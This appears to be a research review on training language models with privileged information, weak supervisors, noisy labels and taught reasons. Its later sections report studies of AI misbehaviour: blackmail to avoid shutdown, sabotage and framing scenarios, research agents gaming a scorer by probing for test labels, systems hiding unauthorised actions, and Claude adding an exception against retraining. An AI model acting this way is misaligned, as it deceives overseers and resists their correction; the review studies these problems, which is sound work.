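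Tian and colleagues found that the full solution worked best for the smallest model, while all three kinds of hint worked better than the full solution for the larger ones. When they repeated part of the experiment with three random seeds and averaged over all checkpoints, the category hint beat the full solution by 1.0 point at 4 billion parameters and 0.6 at 8 billion, but trailed it by 0.3 at 1.7 billion. The differences are small but consistent at the two larger sizes. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that their plan beat the full solution at every size.

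Plans helped little unless they were relevant and in order. When Zhao and colleagues gave the 4-billion-parameter teacher a plan for a different problem, the student scored 61.8 per cent, the same as without training. With a scrambled plan, it scored 62.2 per cent. These results may still be consistent with He and colleagues' success with irrelevant solutions, because a student moving towards its teacher can learn something specific from a good plan, while one moving away from its teacher mostly learns to hesitate more.

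Models trained with full solutions also learned to write as if they had the material the teacher had. In 2.2 per cent of their responses to new problems, they referred to an answer key, hint or reference solution that wasn't there, compared with 0.4 per cent for models trained with plans.

Another option is to tailor the help to the student's attempt. Robert and Qader describe work by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic model copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Students whose teacher was given this critique scored 5.3 points higher than those whose teacher was given the reference solution. The reference solution changed the teacher's predictions at every token, including those that were already right, whereas the critique changed them mainly at the mistakes. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026)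 similarly reports that, across 16 kinds of help on agent tasks, help worked best when it produced a strong correction aimed at the student's actual errors. Thinking models benefited less consistently than others. Human teachers follow much the same principle when they remove steps from worked examples according to what each student can already do.

### Comparing the harm with expertise reversal

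Expertise reversal predicts that a solution that helps a weak learner will hold back a strong one. Some of these results fit that prediction, since solutions most clearly harmed thinking models, which are the better reasoners, and the full solution lost its advantage over vaguer hints as models grew. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the full solution added 4.4 points for the smallest model, nothing for the middle one and 1.3 for the largest.

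Qiu and Agarwal found a similar pattern. At points where an attempt had gone wrong, they let either the student or the informed teacher choose how to continue. Letting the teacher choose raised the smallest model's success rate from 57.4 to 63.1 per cent. It made almost no difference to the 4-billion-parameter model and slightly lowered the largest model's rate, from 80.5 to 79.3 per cent.

But the harm is not closely related to skill. Among Kaur and colleagues' five thinking models, the weakest lost the most, and the strongest lost only a little over half as much. Imitating an informed teacher also harmed models with thinking off in He and colleagues' experiments and, slightly, in Li and colleagues'. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B with thinking off fell from about 25 to 23 per cent on AIME 2024. These models scored far lower than they did with thinking on, so they should have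 had the most to gain from a worked solution.

The single-model comparisons raise a further problem. Qwen3-4B had the same parameters, and so the same knowledge, whether it wrote its training attempts with thinking on or off. It solves more problems with thinking on, so it could be considered effectively more expert in that mode, but people who no longer need worked examples don't become beginners again when asked to answer quickly.

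Response length makes it harder to tell whether training has harmed a model. Kaur and colleagues' models looked better than before when the length limit was short and worse when it was long. A comparison at one limit could therefore show a benefit for models that write briefly and harm for models that write at length, even if training had shortened every model's reasoning by the same proportion.

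The most likely cause is also different. Students in the worked-example experiments read the solutions themselves. In self-distillation, the student model never sees the solution and learns to imitate a teacher that has. It probably picks up the teacher's brisk, confident manner without the knowledge that justifies it. This habit would harm beginners as well as experts, but it would do more harm to a learner that normally catches many of its own mistakes.

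Robotics researchers call this problem the imitation gap. Robert and Qader describe a car that learned to drive from a camera by imitating an agent that could see the exact layout of the scene. This worked because the camera image contained the information the agent had. Imitation fails when the teacher acts on something the learner cannot find out. A mathematics problem falls between these two cases, because the student can often work out what the solution contains, but only by doing the checking that the teacher skips.

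Redundancy, one proposed cause of expertise reversal in people, explains little here because a step the student already expects produces almost no correction. Conflict, another proposed cause, fits better because the damage comes from places where the student and teacher disagree. But they often disagree about whether to stop and check, rather than about which method to use.

ExPO seems to show the opposite effect, with gains in weaker, non-thinking models. Kim and colleagues' imitation experiment is an especially close comparison because both teams had a model write reasoning while seeing privileged information and then trained it on that reasoning. Zhou and colleagues' models improved most on the hardest problems, while Kim and colleagues' thinking model lost more than half its score. Expertise reversal would explain this difference, but Zhou and colleagues' models also probably expressed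 little doubt to begin with, which would explain it too. ExPO also showed the model only the answer, and its reinforcement learning gave the explanations little weight and kept rewarding the model's own successful attempts. Training with answer-conditioned explanations doesn't always harm a thinking model, since Lin and colleagues' small one improved with it.

There is modest evidence that stronger models need less detailed help, but the large losses in thinking models are probably not expertise reversal. Unfounded confidence explains more of the results, including the harm to models with thinking off.

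### Varying skill and help together

Tian and colleagues came closest to the experiment that would settle this, but they changed the training recipe along with model size, and their teachers had thinking on while their students had it off. A better experiment would use several checkpoints from one model's training, so that the learners differ in skill but not in size or style. Each checkpoint would train on the same problems with teachers given no extra information, the final answer, a plan, the full solution, or an unrelated solution of the same length. Thinking would be either on or off for both teacher and student. Researchers would then test every model without help on new problems, at several length limits and with several random seeds.

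| Comparison | If expertise reversal is the cause | If unfounded confidence is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and strong checkpoints | The full solution helps weak ones and harms strong ones | It harms any checkpoint that relies on checking its work |
| Training problems the model can and can't already solve | Harm comes mainly from problems it can solve | Harm comes from both |
| Relevant and unrelated solutions | Only relevant ones become harmful as skill grows | Both do harm |
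| Leaving words of doubt out of the loss | Little change | Less harm |

Zhang and colleagues have already run the last comparison and found almost no difference in accuracy or in how often the model used such words. But they used short, direct attempts, where self-distillation was helping, so there was no harm to undo. The comparison needs repeating with long thinking attempts.

A small laboratory could run these experiments. Robert and Qader report that training Qwen3-1.7B with short attempts takes about 15 minutes on four of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that rate, training every combination of five checkpoints, five kinds of help and three seeds would take 75 runs, or about 19 hours. Long thinking attempts would take more time, and testing would add to the total.

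## Strong models taught by weaker supervisors

ExPO and self-distillation both need a correct answer or solution. When a task is too hard for human supervisors, they can still write an answer key, but some answers will be wrong and they won't know which ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studies this situation by having a small model, instead of people, supervise a much larger one.

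Their experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels. Then have it label new examples, where it makes some mistakes.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

A student that copied its supervisor exactly would get the supervisor's score, and one that avoided all its mistakes would reach the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the first to the second:

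PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5.

The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. One task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer, which models also do when they provide rewards in place of a verifier.

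| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of two-choice language questions | Above 0.2 with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's own confidence: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the weakest supervisor and strongest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | Going up in steps, with each model labelling for a slightly larger one |
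| Preferred chatbot replies | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on the replies without the rankings: 0.1 to 0.2 higher |

In nearly every case, the student did better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues think this is because the student already learned a lot in pretraining, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. Suppose the task is to identify positive film reviews, and the supervisor misreads sarcasm. A student that can recognize sarcasm may learn what a positive review is more easily than it learns the supervisor's mistakes. So a supervisor can help a more knowledgeable student, a case that none of the classroom studies covered.

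### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

The students still copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time and the student agrees with it 80 per cent of the time, the student must share some of the supervisor's errors.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 0.15, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) derives a similar pattern mathematically for simple neural networks with plenty of data, in which early training corrects the weak labels and further training can undo the improvement.

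The confidence term in the table is meant to prevent this copying. If the student gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and the label is "negative", ordinary training lowers the 0.9, while the extra term pushes it up. The term mostly reduced agreement with the supervisor's mistakes, but smaller students did slightly worse with it than with ordinary training. It can also reinforce answers that are confident but wrong. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes such failures in the weaker model's blind spots, where its labels are least able to correct the student.

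### A gap almost closed on one dataset

The highest reported PGR comes from AI agents that did the research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter one on chatbot preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

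One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, treats each weak label as evidence from an unreliable witness. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80 per cent chance of being the better one, the label favours B, and labels on similar examples are right 60 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

so the student trains mainly towards A, despite the label. This works only if the student's own opinion is worth something. When the researchers tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it added 0.5 points, which could easily be chance, and they blame the weak preferences they got from the untrained model. Of two ideas they moved from chat to other subjects, the best worked on both mathematics and code. The other failed on code, where the student's unaided predictions were poor.

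The 0.97 is probably too optimistic as well. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some tried many random seeds and kept the best result. Some worked out correct test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Even without such tricks, the agents could learn which ideas worked from scores based on the correct labels. People supervising a model beyond their own ability would have no such scores.

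### Small models as stand-ins for people

Burns and colleagues point out two other ways in which their setup may be too easy. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than a large model copies a small one's. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Second, the students had read human-level answers to many of these tasks in pretraining, and knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to bring out.

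PGR compares the student with its supervisor and its ceiling, but not with itself before training. This matters for expertise reversal, because a positive PGR doesn't show that a strong model benefited from a weak supervisor's help. If a model could already score 80 without the labels and training lowered it to 75, its PGR in the example above would still be 0.5. This could happen in practice, since the largest models did about as well on many language tasks with five correct examples in the prompt as after training on correct labels. On the language tasks, larger students recovered more of the gap. In chess, larger students with the same supervisor recovered less, and their accuracy may even have fallen, which looks a little like expertise reversal.

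### Explaining a false answer

These student models learned from labels alone. ExPO also has the model explain each answer in the answer key. If one in five of those answers is wrong, 200 of every 1,000 explanations will support a wrong answer.

Take the weak model with two ways of calculating 17 × 24, and suppose the key gives 398 instead of 408.

| Method | How often the model uses it | Chance it gives 398 | How often, given that the answer is 398 |
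|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from memory | 90% | 10% | 98% |
| Split the 24 | 10% | 2% | 2% |

Half of the model's explanations split the 24 when it was shown the right answer, but almost none do when it is shown 398, because the bad method is more likely to produce a wrong answer. The proof behind ExPO holds even when the answer is wrong, so the explanations here also make 398 more likely on average.

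Explanations for wrong answers can be convincing, so a developer may not be able to spot them by how convincing they are. *ZARA* (2023), a method for training small models to explain their answers, assumes that wrong answers are much harder to justify. That is reasonable in arithmetic, where reaching a wrong answer requires a false step. But in one of the paper's examples, a model answers "couch" when the right answer is "bed", and justifies it with the true statement that people relax on couches. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) found that models conform strongly to an answer they are given, and that even a correct answer doesn't reliably improve their reasoning.

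Chandra and colleagues improved models by training them on solutions with wrong answers, but those solutions were real attempts at the problem. An explanation written to fit a false answer must contain an error or omit the reason the answer is false.

### Wrong answers the model can and can't reach

Ordinary reinforcement learning partly protects a model from errors in the answer key. If the key wrongly lists 398 as the answer and the model never writes 398, the model learns nothing from that problem. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call this kind of wrong label inactive. A wrong label is active if the model sometimes reaches the same wrong answer by itself. Training then rewards the reasoning that led to it.

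They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, varying the proportion of wrong labels. The table shows the model's average score on six mathematics tests, which was 24.8 per cent before training.

| Wrong labels | Inactive | Active | Active, with some labels replaced by the model's usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
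| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Active labels did about as much harm at 10 per cent as inactive ones did at 30. At 90 per cent, active labels left the model worse than when it started. The scores vary by several points, so the small differences in the middle rows mean little.

ExPO would probably remove this protection, because if the answer key were wrong, the model would have to write reasoning towards answers it would never have reached by itself. This is an inference from Yang and colleagues' results, since they didn't show the model the answers.

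Wrong answers seem to do less damage in self-distillation, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a thinking teacher. Li and colleagues gave teachers wrong answers that were either random or followed a fixed rule, and the students' average scores differed by no more than two points. Perhaps a wrong final answer changes the teacher's predictions for only a few tokens, whereas ExPO builds a whole explanation around it.

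Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a model's own mistakes as the wrong labels. Accuracy was 1.5 per cent lower than with correct labels when a tenth of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 per cent lower when all were. They found no safe level of wrong labels, and measured harm even at 20 to 30 per cent. Five improved training algorithms didn't solve the problem.

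When all the labels were wrong, the model's average reward during training was 149 per cent higher than with correct labels, because it easily repeated its own mistakes. A developer watching only the reward would have thought that training was going very well. The model's confidence in its outputs also rose sooner, and its answers were shorter. This fits the prediction from the human studies that learning from wrong material leads to confident error, although the model was rewarded for its answers rather than asked to explain those in the answer key.

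### Random mistakes and shared ones

The kind of mistake also matters. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) calculated how a batch of training would change a model under correct rewards and under faulty ones. They compared the two changes by their cosine, which is 1 if the changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

With 20 per cent of the rewards reversed at random, the expected change pointed in the same direction as with correct rewards. Random errors mostly cancel out over a batch. In theory, they multiply the average step by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the share of rewards reversed, so at 20 per cent the step is 60 per cent of its normal length.

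Wilson and colleagues then reversed the same share of rewards by a rule, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The cosine fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31 per cent this way, it was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly away from correct answers. The harm from one wrong label in five could therefore be minor or severe, depending on whether the errors share a pattern. Human errors often share one, since people who label data may have the same misconception.

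This seems to conflict with Zhu and Kang's finding that no level of error is safe, but Wilson and colleagues measured single updates, while Zhu and Kang went through the same problems three times. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to add up when a model keeps returning to the same problems.

### Training on the majority answer

If there is no answer key, a majority vote can replace it. The model attempts each problem many times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. The vote includes only the model's own answers, so it might seem unable to teach the model anything.

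Training on majority votes worked fairly well in Wilson and colleagues' experiments. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes and, separately, with the correct answers. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a single answer rose by 23.7 points with the votes and 26.2 with the correct answers. The accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose much less with the votes, from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent, but reached 84.5 per cent with the correct answers. Training on the votes mainly taught the model to give on its first try the answer it already gave most often.

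The training did teach the model something more. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest test problems. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance would produce, although the model hadn't trained on any of them. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a problem's own label accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem, so correct votes on other problems can outweigh a wrong vote on that one.

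This stops working when most votes are wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that false majorities become much more common as problems get harder. Training on a false majority makes the wrong answer more common in the next round of attempts, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model was trained this way on competition problems where its votes were nearly always wrong. Its answers came to agree almost completely, while its accuracy fell to zero. An overseer who took agreement as a sign of correctness would have trusted the model more as its accuracy fell.

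Agreement among a model's answers may be more useful for correcting an answer key than for replacing one. For the results in the last column of the table above, Yang and colleagues replaced a label when the model's most common answer had stayed the same over time and was becoming more frequent. With half the labels active and wrong, this raised the score from 35.5 to 41.9 per cent, while training on votes alone reached 36.9. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that adding a few correct labels also substantially reduced collapse when the labels tended to go to problems where the vote was wrong. However, a developer without an answer key has to guess which problems those are.

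### Verifiers and easier problems

A verifier avoids the circularity of voting, but many verifiers compare answers with a key that people wrote. An earlier study had concluded that models can learn from entirely wrong labels. Zhu and Kang rechecked a set of its supposedly wrong answers and removed 16.4 per cent of them because they were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checker rejected a right answer because it was written in a different form, as if the answer were 0.5 and the key gave 1/2.

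They also checked a random sample of 600 questions from BIRD, a widely used set of database queries written by people, and found faults in 372 (62 per cent). Models trained on the original sample were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate than models trained on the corrected version. Proof checkers don't need an answer key, but people still have to state the theorem correctly, and most tasks have nothing like a proof checker.

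The remaining option is to train on problems that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalization. The results from faulty keys give some reason for hope. With half the labels wrong, Yang and colleagues' model at first improved about as quickly on the mislabelled problems as on the others, so correct labels on some problems helped with the rest. But the researchers chose the mislabelled problems at random, and those problems were no harder than the others. Carrying a skill over to harder or less familiar problems is a bigger step. Kaur and colleagues' non-thinking models got better at the number game they had practised but not at competition mathematics.

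Wen and colleagues tested this step more directly in programming. The student trained on judging whether solutions to easy and medium problems were correct, and was then tested on harder problems. The agents' best method still worked there, but so did some of their shortcuts. For example, the agents could sort solutions by which model had written them, since some models were right more often than others. This was also true on the harder problems, so a good score on them didn't prove that the student had learned to judge code.

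The opposite can also happen, when a shortcut works on every easy problem but fails on hard ones. Short programs that pass their tests usually do what the user asked, and a person can confirm this by reading them. A model trained on such programs could learn either to do what the user asked or just to pass the tests. Both fit the easy examples, and they may lead to different behavior only in programs too long for anyone to check.

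## Teaching Claude reasons as well as examples of good behaviour

Teaching values and conduct raises the same problem as the short programs that pass their tests, and there is no answer key. A model trained on many examples of an AI refusing to blackmail someone might learn either that blackmail is wrong or only how to respond when a prompt looks like those examples. Researchers at Anthropic tried to get the first result by adding reasons to the examples.

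Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to reduce misbehaviour in three fictional scenarios, working mostly with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the base models behind them. In one scenario, Claude reads a company's emails and discovers that a man called Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut Claude down. Claude can threaten to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancels the shutdown. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4, used blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research. The other two scenarios tempt the model to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

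Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in Claude's safety training. The training consisted almost entirely of conversations, but in these scenarios the model acts by itself and uses tools. They think the model therefore fell back on what it had read about AIs, including a lot of science fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

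### Training on the test and training on advice

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios like the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of these scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave. This training lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent.

They then had the model respond to such scenarios with extra instructions. The best version told it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The researchers removed these instructions before training, and misbehaviour fell to 3 per cent.

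The model behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but its reasoning differed between them. In one transcript written without the instructions, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It mostly discusses its goals and says only briefly that it rejects sabotage. In one written with the instructions, an AI has a chance to alter performance data to its own advantage. It explains that this would falsify records and plans to object openly through the proper channels.

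In a third set of training data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
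|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with fuller ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set with fuller ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

These scores alone could mislead a developer, because some of the training data closely resembled the tests. Anthropic also ran an automated assessment that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests didn't improve results on that assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for avoiding misaligned behaviour.

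One model in that comparison was trained on the 85-million-token set, which apparently contained the fuller reasoning. If so, training on reasons nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but didn't by itself improve conduct elsewhere. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on cases like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

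### Documents and stories about a well-behaved AI

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution, written to look like blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that follow it. The stories gave the characters' reasons as well as their actions. They weren't about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

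After a small amount of ordinary chat training, models that had been trained on a large set of these documents and stories blackmailed people 19 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for models that hadn't. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table above because they cover only blackmail, and the starting model and amount of data were different.

Training on the constitution documents also improved scores on a lighter version of the separate assessment, and the improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning, but this result doesn't show what the stories contributed on their own. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour in the test scenarios by a factor of 1.3 to 3, though Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure why. They wrote many of the stories to show good mental health, such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but say any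 stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked.

### Who wrote the reasons

Claude wrote most of the reasons. For the advice data, Claude Sonnet 4 drafted and improved the users' questions, then answered them under an instruction to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude, given the relevant part of the constitution, rewrote each answer. The main experiments then trained Claude Sonnet 4 itself on the results. Many people and several Claude models contributed to the constitution.

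As in ExPO, the model wrote text with help in its context and later trained on that text without the help. Here, the help was a set of principles rather than an answer. The reasons in the text are about what someone should do, not how Claude reached its advice, so they are closer to self-explanations than to self-reports.

The resemblance to the human experiments is only partial. The children in Siegler's experiments explained an answer they knew was right, while Claude composed its advice and its reasons together. The constitution documents are even less like self-explanation, because they describe how Claude behaves and why, as a textbook would, and the model being trained only has to predict their text.

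After training, the model gave its own reasons. In one blackmail scenario, it considered five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and accepted the shutdown. It may have learned to apply a principle to a new case, as students do in transfer tests, or it may have learned to write in a principled style. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat and Singh, 2026) found that some models' stated moral reasons were systematically inconsistent with the actions they chose.

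The choice of model to write training examples can affect how the trained model behaves, even when nothing looks wrong with the examples. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared models trained on examples of tool use that Claude or Gemini had written from identical, harmless instructions. The models leaked information in 11.0 per cent of tests after training on Claude's examples and 15.5 per cent after training on Gemini's, compared with 4.6 per cent at baseline.

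The writer of training documents can also change what they teach. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help write documents that would make a model accept correction by people, even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception that let a model decline to carry out changes it found abhorrent. However much of this material the trained model saw, it never consented to objectionable retraining. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests people should check the reasons a model writes for training.

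### Reasons, better answers and variety

The amount of data probably doesn't explain the main results. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every set and got similar results. The advice set also worked best even though it had the fewest tokens.

The effect of the reasons is harder to separate from the effect of better answers. The instructions that produced fuller reasoning also told the model how to behave, so its responses may have shown better conduct as well as better explanations of it. Without the final rewrite of the advice, misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent, even though Claude had already been instructed to follow the constitution when writing those answers. Advice alone wasn't enough, but the rewrite could have improved the recommendations, the reasons or both.

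Nor do the experiments separate reasons from variety:

| Situation in the training data | Good behaviour, little reasoning | Good behaviour, fuller reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The AI faces a dilemma, as in the tests | 15% | 3% |
| A user faces a dilemma and asks for advice | No result | About 1% |

To test the missing condition, researchers could train a model on Claude's recommendations with the explanations replaced by irrelevant text of the same length. If that model did nearly as well on the separate assessment, the unfamiliar situations would account for most of the improvement.

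Variety seems to help even without extra reasons. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions to some of the conversations they used for reinforcement learning. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools weren't useful for answering them, but the model improved somewhat faster on the tests.

### Refusals with the reasoning removed

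In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) more directly compared training on behaviour alone with training on behaviour and reasons. They told thinking models that a request was harmful and that they should refuse it, then collected the models' reasoning and refusals. A separate safety model removed unsafe responses. The researchers trained each model on the remaining responses, with the instruction removed, and on its normal responses to harmless requests. In a second version, they deleted the reasoning from the refusals.

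Each score below is the average of the rates of harmful responses on three tests and the rate of refusing harmless requests on a fourth, so lower is better.

| Model | Before training | Refusals with reasoning | Refusals alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2% | 29.6% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 19.1% | 33.7% |

Including reasoning in the refusals made a large difference to the two bigger models, but the smallest did slightly better without it. However, the models trained on refusals without reasoning still saw full reasoning in the responses to harmless requests. Lee and colleagues suspect that having to learn when to reason disrupted these models' reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter model also scored 3.5 points lower on mathematics and science when the refusals contained no reasoning.

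An experiment in *R1-ACT* (2025) had a similar result. Training on refusals alone made a model much safer but considerably worse at reasoning. Adding a reasoning structure to the refusals preserved its reasoning ability. The model then refused too many harmless requests, until the researchers added 100 harmless examples to the training data.

Lee and colleagues also trained two small models on each other's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B improved its safety score by 14.3 points with Qwen's reasoning, compared with 8.0 with its own. But the swap lowered both models' scores on reasoning tests, and Qwen lost 22.6 points. Training a model on its own reasoning may therefore do less damage to its other abilities but not be the best way to teach it safety.

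Reasons aren't always useful in other kinds of training. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found that reasons helped considerably on some difficult tasks, but on simpler ones they helped less or distracted the model. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), only one method of adding reasons consistently did better than training on the correct labels alone.

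### Good behaviour on topics the documents left out

Outside Anthropic, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Pretraining*) tested training text similar to the company's documents and stories. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1 per cent of one model's training text described AIs that behaved well in high-stakes situations and explained why they avoided the alternative. Other language models wrote these documents, so the reasons were not the trained model's own.

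The researchers then asked each model which of two actions an AI would take. On topics the documents covered, the model trained on them chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a model trained without them. On topics the documents didn't cover, the figures were 6 and 40 per cent. After both models had received the same further training and were given a prompt asking for good behaviour, the rates on the covered topics were 9 and 34 per cent.

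This is strong evidence that training on documents about well-behaved AIs can affect a model's answers on new topics. It doesn't show that the reasons in the documents caused the effect, because no model was trained on documents that described the same good behaviour without reasons. Documents about badly behaved AIs also gave reasons, but they raised the rate of bad choices only from 45 to 51 per cent and had no effect on new topics. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well through a long task with tools. When the researchers later trained their models on narrowly harmful data, the documents about well-behaved AIs didn't prevent the harm from spreading to other behaviour.

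### Lindsey's warning about narrow effects

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This agrees with the finding that training on cases like the tests didn't improve results on the separate assessment. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes another example, from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which standard alignment training made a model behave safely in chat but not in agentic tasks.

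Lindsey's statement is harder to reconcile with the more hopeful results. Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and its recent models never use blackmail in the test. Yet Lindsey also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to hide unauthorised actions. Teaching reasons may have made such behaviour rarer without preventing it. Other training may also have encouraged it, since Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

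They also found that models trained on the documents gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that a model can learn the values the constitution sets out for Claude without consistently giving them as its own.

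## People who must check a stronger system

If Claude's account of its values changes with the wording of the question, an overseer can't assume the account is accurate. She also has to judge the model's work, and may rely on its explanations to do so. An explanation can be reliable about the subject but not about the model, or the reverse.

### True steps that didn't produce the answer

A model that recalls that 17 × 24 is 408 can still write out correct steps for the multiplication. A student or another model could learn from those steps, but they are a false account of how the model got its answer.

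The answer-conditioned explanations in ExPO have the same weakness, though they can still teach well because training needs only reasoning that leads to the right answer. After training, the model works without seeing the answer. It may use the steps it writes, or it may still guess and write steps that fit the guess, and the text could look the same either way. One check is to change a step and let the model continue. If someone inserts 17 × 4 = 58 and the model still ends with 408 without correcting the line, the written steps probably didn't determine the answer.

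An overseer who can check every step needs to know where the steps came from only if she wants to predict what the model will do on other problems, or if the answer depends on something the model left out.

### Training models to describe their own behaviour

Researchers have tried to make self-reports more accurate by training models on how well the reports match behaviour. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) starts with very simple reports. A model labels a sentence such as "I hate waking up early" as negative and names the word that mattered most. The researchers then blank out that word and ask for the label again. If the label changes, they count the report as faithful.

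The researchers made training examples by blanking out each word in turn and finding the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its own label. They trained two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on three classification tasks. The models learned to report that word in one of three formats: naming it, blanking it out, or replacing it to reverse the label.

The share of faithful reports rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and format, but it stayed below half in 17 of them. When the smaller model named a word in a social media post, for example, the share rose from 12 to 30 per cent. Even the reports that the researchers constructed for training passed the test only 30 to 44 per cent of the time on these posts, presumably because many sentences contain several words that point to the same label. A report can therefore fail the test without being false.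 Doi and colleagues didn't examine whether the improved reports helped anyone predict what the models would do.

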